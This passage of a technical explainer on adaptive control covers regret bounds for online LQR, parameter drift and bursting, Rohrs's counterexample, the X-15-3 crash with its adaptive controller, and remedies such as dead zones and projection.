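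The state limit in step 3 grows with time because the largest noise term seen so far grows. This works in the proof, but on a real machine the limit has to stay inside the region of attraction of $K_0$, as with the fallback rules in the previous section. For the one-state plant with inputs limited to 1, the edge of that region is at 10. With unit noise, a state limit of exactly $\log t$ passes 10 after about 22,000 steps.

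### Regret

Theorists judge these algorithms by their regret, the extra cost of learning compared with knowing the plant from the start:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(c_t - J_\star\right),$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $J_\star$ is the optimal average cost. For a plant that starts at rest, Vignola and colleagues use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u - Kx)^\top S\,(u - Kx) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[x(T+1)^\top P\,x(T+1)\right],$$

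with $S = R + B^\top P B$ and the optimal gain $K$. For the algorithm above, $u - Kx = (\hat K_t - K)x + \eta$. The regret therefore has two sources, the error in the gain and the exploration noise, and reducing the noise makes the gain less accurate.

Mania and colleagues work out the best compromise. With exploration variance $v$ over $T$ steps, the model error is about $1/\sqrt{vT}$. The robust method of Dean and colleagues had a bound on excess cost proportional to the model error, so over $T$ steps the bound on regret has the form

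$$\sqrt{T/v} + Tv.$$

The two terms balance at $v = T^{-1/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. For certainty equivalence, the excess cost is proportional to the square of the error, and the sum becomes

$$1/v + Tv.$$

Now the balance is at $v = T^{-1/2}$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt T$. Over a million steps, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. (The faster rate for robust control that Fujinami and colleagues proved later should narrow this gap.)

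In the one-state example, exploration that starts at the size of the process noise adds about $5.5\sigma^2\sqrt T$ to the total cost over $T$ steps. That is 3% of the optimal cost over 10,000 steps and 0.3% over a million.

If the plant is fully unknown, no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ regret in the worst case by more than a constant factor, but some plants allow much lower regret. Vignola and colleagues prove a regret bound proportional to $\log^2(5T)$ under a condition they call controller identifiability, which requires that any model error undetectable under the optimal gain also leave the designed gain unchanged. Minimum variance control of a one-state plant meets this condition because the undetectable errors preserve the ratio $a/b$, which determines the gain. Their algorithm explores only during a short initial phase and then runs certainty-equivalent gains without added noise.

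They tested it on a linearised cart and pole for 700,000 steps, with 100 random seeds. Knowing the pole's length is enough for controller identifiability here, because it fixes the direction in which the motor pushes the state. The regret was consistent with the logarithmic bound when the length was known, and grew visibly faster when it wasn't. The limits that trigger the return to $K_0$ were never reached, so the experiment provides little evidence about the fallback.

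The same paper gives a family of two-state plants for which no algorithm can guarantee regret below

$$\frac{0.00036}{1+r}\sqrt T - 2.4 .$$

Even without an input cost ($r = 0$), this exceeds zero only after about 44 million steps. The growth rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how an algorithm performs over a practical run.

### What low regret does not promise

Regret adds up the cost over the whole run, so the total can fail to reveal one large deviation in a long, otherwise quiet run. In the one-state example, a million steps of exploration cost about 5,500, the same as a single deviation to 56 times the noise's standard deviation. Regret counts the two equally, but the deviation could destroy a machine.

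Vignola and colleagues point out that regret has a standard deviation of order $\sqrt T$ even under the optimal controller, because the noise differs from run to run. In the one-state example, the standard deviation is about 290 over 10,000 steps, so the regret from a single run is weak evidence about the algorithm.

A bound on regret may also hold only with a stated probability, and it need not limit the cost in the remaining runs. A bound on expected regret includes those runs, so the algorithm has to make failures rare and limit their cost. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues returns permanently to $K_0$ if a state or gain exceeds its limit. The extra cost of running $K_0$ from then on grows linearly with $T$, so they choose settings that keep the probability of failure below $1/T^2$, which is one in a million for a run of 1,000 steps. The calculation assumes a linear plant and Gaussian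 noise.

### Drift and bursting

Adaptive controllers for changing plants usually give old data less weight. This weighting keeps the estimator from accumulating information indefinitely and can make a controller that has worked for a long time fail suddenly.

Suppose the one-state plant has run for a long time near its optimal gain of −0.703. The data determine $\hat a - 0.703\,\hat b = 0.397$ quite accurately, but the estimates can drift along this line. If the estimator has an effective memory of about 1,000 steps and the exploration noise is a twentieth of the process noise, the standard error of $\hat b$ is 0.63. An estimate of $\hat b = 0.1$ is then only 1.4 standard errors from the truth. The matching $\hat a$ is 0.467, and the optimal gain for this model is −0.059. Under that gain, the real state grows by 4% per step.

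The growing state and the changed gain make the data informative again. The estimates recover, the controller brings the state back, and the loop becomes quiet, so the drift can start again. Control engineers call these outbreaks bursting. A trial that ends during a quiet period will not show them.

### Rohrs's counterexample

By 1980 researchers had proved several adaptive schemes stable for plants with unknown parameters. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed that fast dynamics missing from the model could make such schemes unstable. They had presented earlier versions of this work since the start of the decade. *Adaptive Control* lists similar examples by Egardt in 1979 and by Ioannou and Kokotovic in 1983.

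Their main example adjusts its gains directly, without estimating a model. The designer assumes a plant with one state and wants its output $y$ to follow the output $y_M$ of a reference model. In transfer functions, with $s$ for differentiation, the assumed plant and the reference model are

$$\frac{2}{s+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3}{s+3}.$$

The input is $u = k_y y + k_r r$, where $r$ is the command. With the error $e = y - y_M$, the gains change according to

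$$\dot k_y = -e\,y, \qquad \dot k_r = -e\,r .$$

If the output is too high while the command is positive, for example, $k_r$ falls. On the assumed plant this scheme is provably stable. The simulated plant was

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The second factor has a steady gain of 1 and is about fifteen times faster than the first, so slow signals hardly reveal it. It matters when the gain is large. On the assumed plant, making $k_y$ more negative never causes instability. The full closed loop has the characteristic polynomial

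$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 - 458\,k_y,$$

which is stable only for $k_y$ between −17 and 0.5. At the lower limit it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second.

All the runs below started with $k_y = -0.65$ and $k_r = 1.14$, which would stabilise the full plant if they stayed fixed.

| Command $r$ | Disturbance on the measured output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable |
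| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | output settles for a long time, then unstable |

The loop can fail in two ways. At 16.1 radians per second, it lags by 180°, so the adaptation's correction enlarges the error instead of reducing it. In the first run, the oscillation and the gains grew steadily until the loop became violently unstable, although the gains were still well inside the range that is stable when they are fixed. The stability proofs had excluded this mechanism by assuming that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, the number of poles minus the number of zeros. At 8 radians per second, the lag is only 133°, and this mechanism does not operate.

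The other way is parameter drift, and the last row of the table shows it most simply. When the command is zero, the error equals the measured output, so the rule becomes $\dot k_y = -e^2$ and the gain can only decrease. As $k_y$ becomes more negative, the error shrinks but never reaches zero, because the disturbance is always there. If the output stays close to its steady value, the error is $3/(1 - 2k_y)$, and $k_y$ reaches −17 after about 800 seconds.

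Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. With a disturbance of 0.3 instead of 3, the same calculation gives about 22 hours. The fault is still present with a smaller disturbance, but it is harder to find. Others had suggested low-pass filters as a remedy, but these did not help because filtering the error only moved the dangerous frequency lower.

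In a 1983 report with the same title, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that these algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other control methods unless someone solved the problem. In the 1985 version, they accepted using the algorithms where a backup controller or another safety net can guarantee stability. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström argued that the main cause was poor excitation. A constant command carries enough information to determine one parameter, but the scheme adjusts two, so they can drift along a curve until the gain is too large. The bursting example has the same problem, although only one of the two schemes estimates a model.

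### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. Of the three built, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. The X-15-3 crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) reports that this was the only fatal accident in 199 X-15 flights.

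The MH-96 adjusted its gains without estimating a model. It raised them until the control signal began to oscillate at a frequency where engineers expected instability, then lowered them. This kept the gains close to the stability limit throughout the flight. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) reports that pilots generally rated the X-15-3, which used the MH-96, as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, or higher.

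According to the account they summarise, an electrical disturbance during the climb slightly degraded control. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre became excessive, and the aircraft's heading began to drift. At its peak altitude of 81 kilometres it was pointing 15° off course. It turned further during the descent and entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at about 36 kilometres but was then in an inverted dive. The MH-96 began a limit cycle that prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 20 kilometres.

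The official investigation attributed the loss of control mainly to the pilot, citing distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo, and found that the electrical disturbance had added to the pilot's workload. It blamed the adaptive controller for the final oscillation and break-up that followed the spin.

Dydek and colleagues later asked whether a control failure could also explain the earlier events. They had no flight recordings from the accident, so they simulated the aircraft and a reconstruction of the MH-96. To represent the electrical disturbance, they assumed that one of the two surfaces controlling both pitch and roll lost 80% of its effectiveness. The simulated aircraft then drifted in heading, paused at about 15°, departed from its path and went into a spin, with a limit cycle in the adaptive gains. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery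 from the spin.

This shows that such a failure could have caused much of what happened, but not that it did. They assumed the 80% figure, and the account they started from describes the loss of control as slight. Their modern adaptive controller completed the simulated flight despite the same failure, and they conclude that all the X-15 flights would have been safe with this controller. One simulated failure is weak evidence for that claim, especially since they designed the controller to handle a loss of control effectiveness.

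In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and their own simulations of the controller. They point to electrical power, flight control and instrument failures, which affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions, and to oversights in the design of the displays. The accident therefore supports a narrower lesson than Rohrs's counterexample: a controller that keeps its gains near the stability limit has little margin left when the aircraft enters a condition its designers did not expect.

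### Four repairs and their costs

A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a set threshold. In the example with a constant disturbance of 3, a threshold of 0.5 stops the drift at $k_y = -2.5$, far from the limit of −17. But the controller then never corrects its gains for errors below 0.5. The engineer also has to know roughly how large the disturbances are, because with a threshold below about 0.09, the drift would continue until the loop became unstable.

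Projection keeps the gains or estimates inside a fixed range. In the bursting example, requiring $\hat b \ge 0.5$ limits the drift along the line to a gain of −0.44, where the plant's closed-loop coefficient is 0.66. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, prove that projection keeps an adaptive loop bounded for any command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. They describe most earlier repairs as qualitative or only locally valid, and often dependent on a sufficiently varied command. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use projection for linear plants with several measured states.

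The range must contain a good gain and exclude dangerous ones, so the engineer must already know something about the missing dynamics. If the plant changes so much that the right gain lies outside the range, the controller cannot reach it. A bounded loop may still oscillate or follow its command badly.

Persistent excitation means moving the plant enough, at all times, to determine every parameter being adjusted. In the bursting example, raising the exploration noise from a twentieth to a fifth of the process noise reduces the standard error of $\hat b$ from 0.63 to 0.16. An estimate of 0.1 is then more than five standard errors from the true value. Exploration now adds 6% to the optimal cost instead of 0.4%, and because the exploration never ends, regret grows in proportion to $T$. The decaying noise of online LQR avoids this linear growth, but it relies on the plant never changing and the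 estimator never forgetting data.

The excitation also needs the right frequencies. The command at 16.1 radians per second that destabilised Rohrs's plant was rich enough by the usual definition. Åström recommends signals slow enough not to excite the unmodelled dynamics and large enough to outweigh disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues warn that even then the loop may tolerate only extremely small model errors. If the operator will not accept extra motion, Åström suggests monitoring the excitation and switching the adaptation off when the excitation is too weak, so that the model is not fitted to bad data.

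Infrequent updates leave time to test each gain. Mania and colleagues describe a scheme in which each period between redesigns is twice as long as the last. That gives about 20 redesigns in a million steps, few enough for the engineer to check each gain as in the previous section. But if the plant changes just after an update at step 500,000, the controller runs on the old model for about another 500,000 steps. Slowing a continuous adaptation rule is less useful. In the example with the constant disturbance, adapting at a tenth of the speed only delays the instability from 800 seconds to 8,000.

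*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems (2026)* proves that a certainty-equivalent adaptive controller keeps its stability guarantee if the unmodelled dynamics stay below a threshold. A more detailed model, such as a larger neural network, can leave less of the plant unmodelled, but it can also react more sharply to small changes in its inputs, which lowers the threshold. To judge whether the adaptive loop is safer, the engineer therefore has to compare the remaining error with the new threshold, not just check how well the model fits the data.
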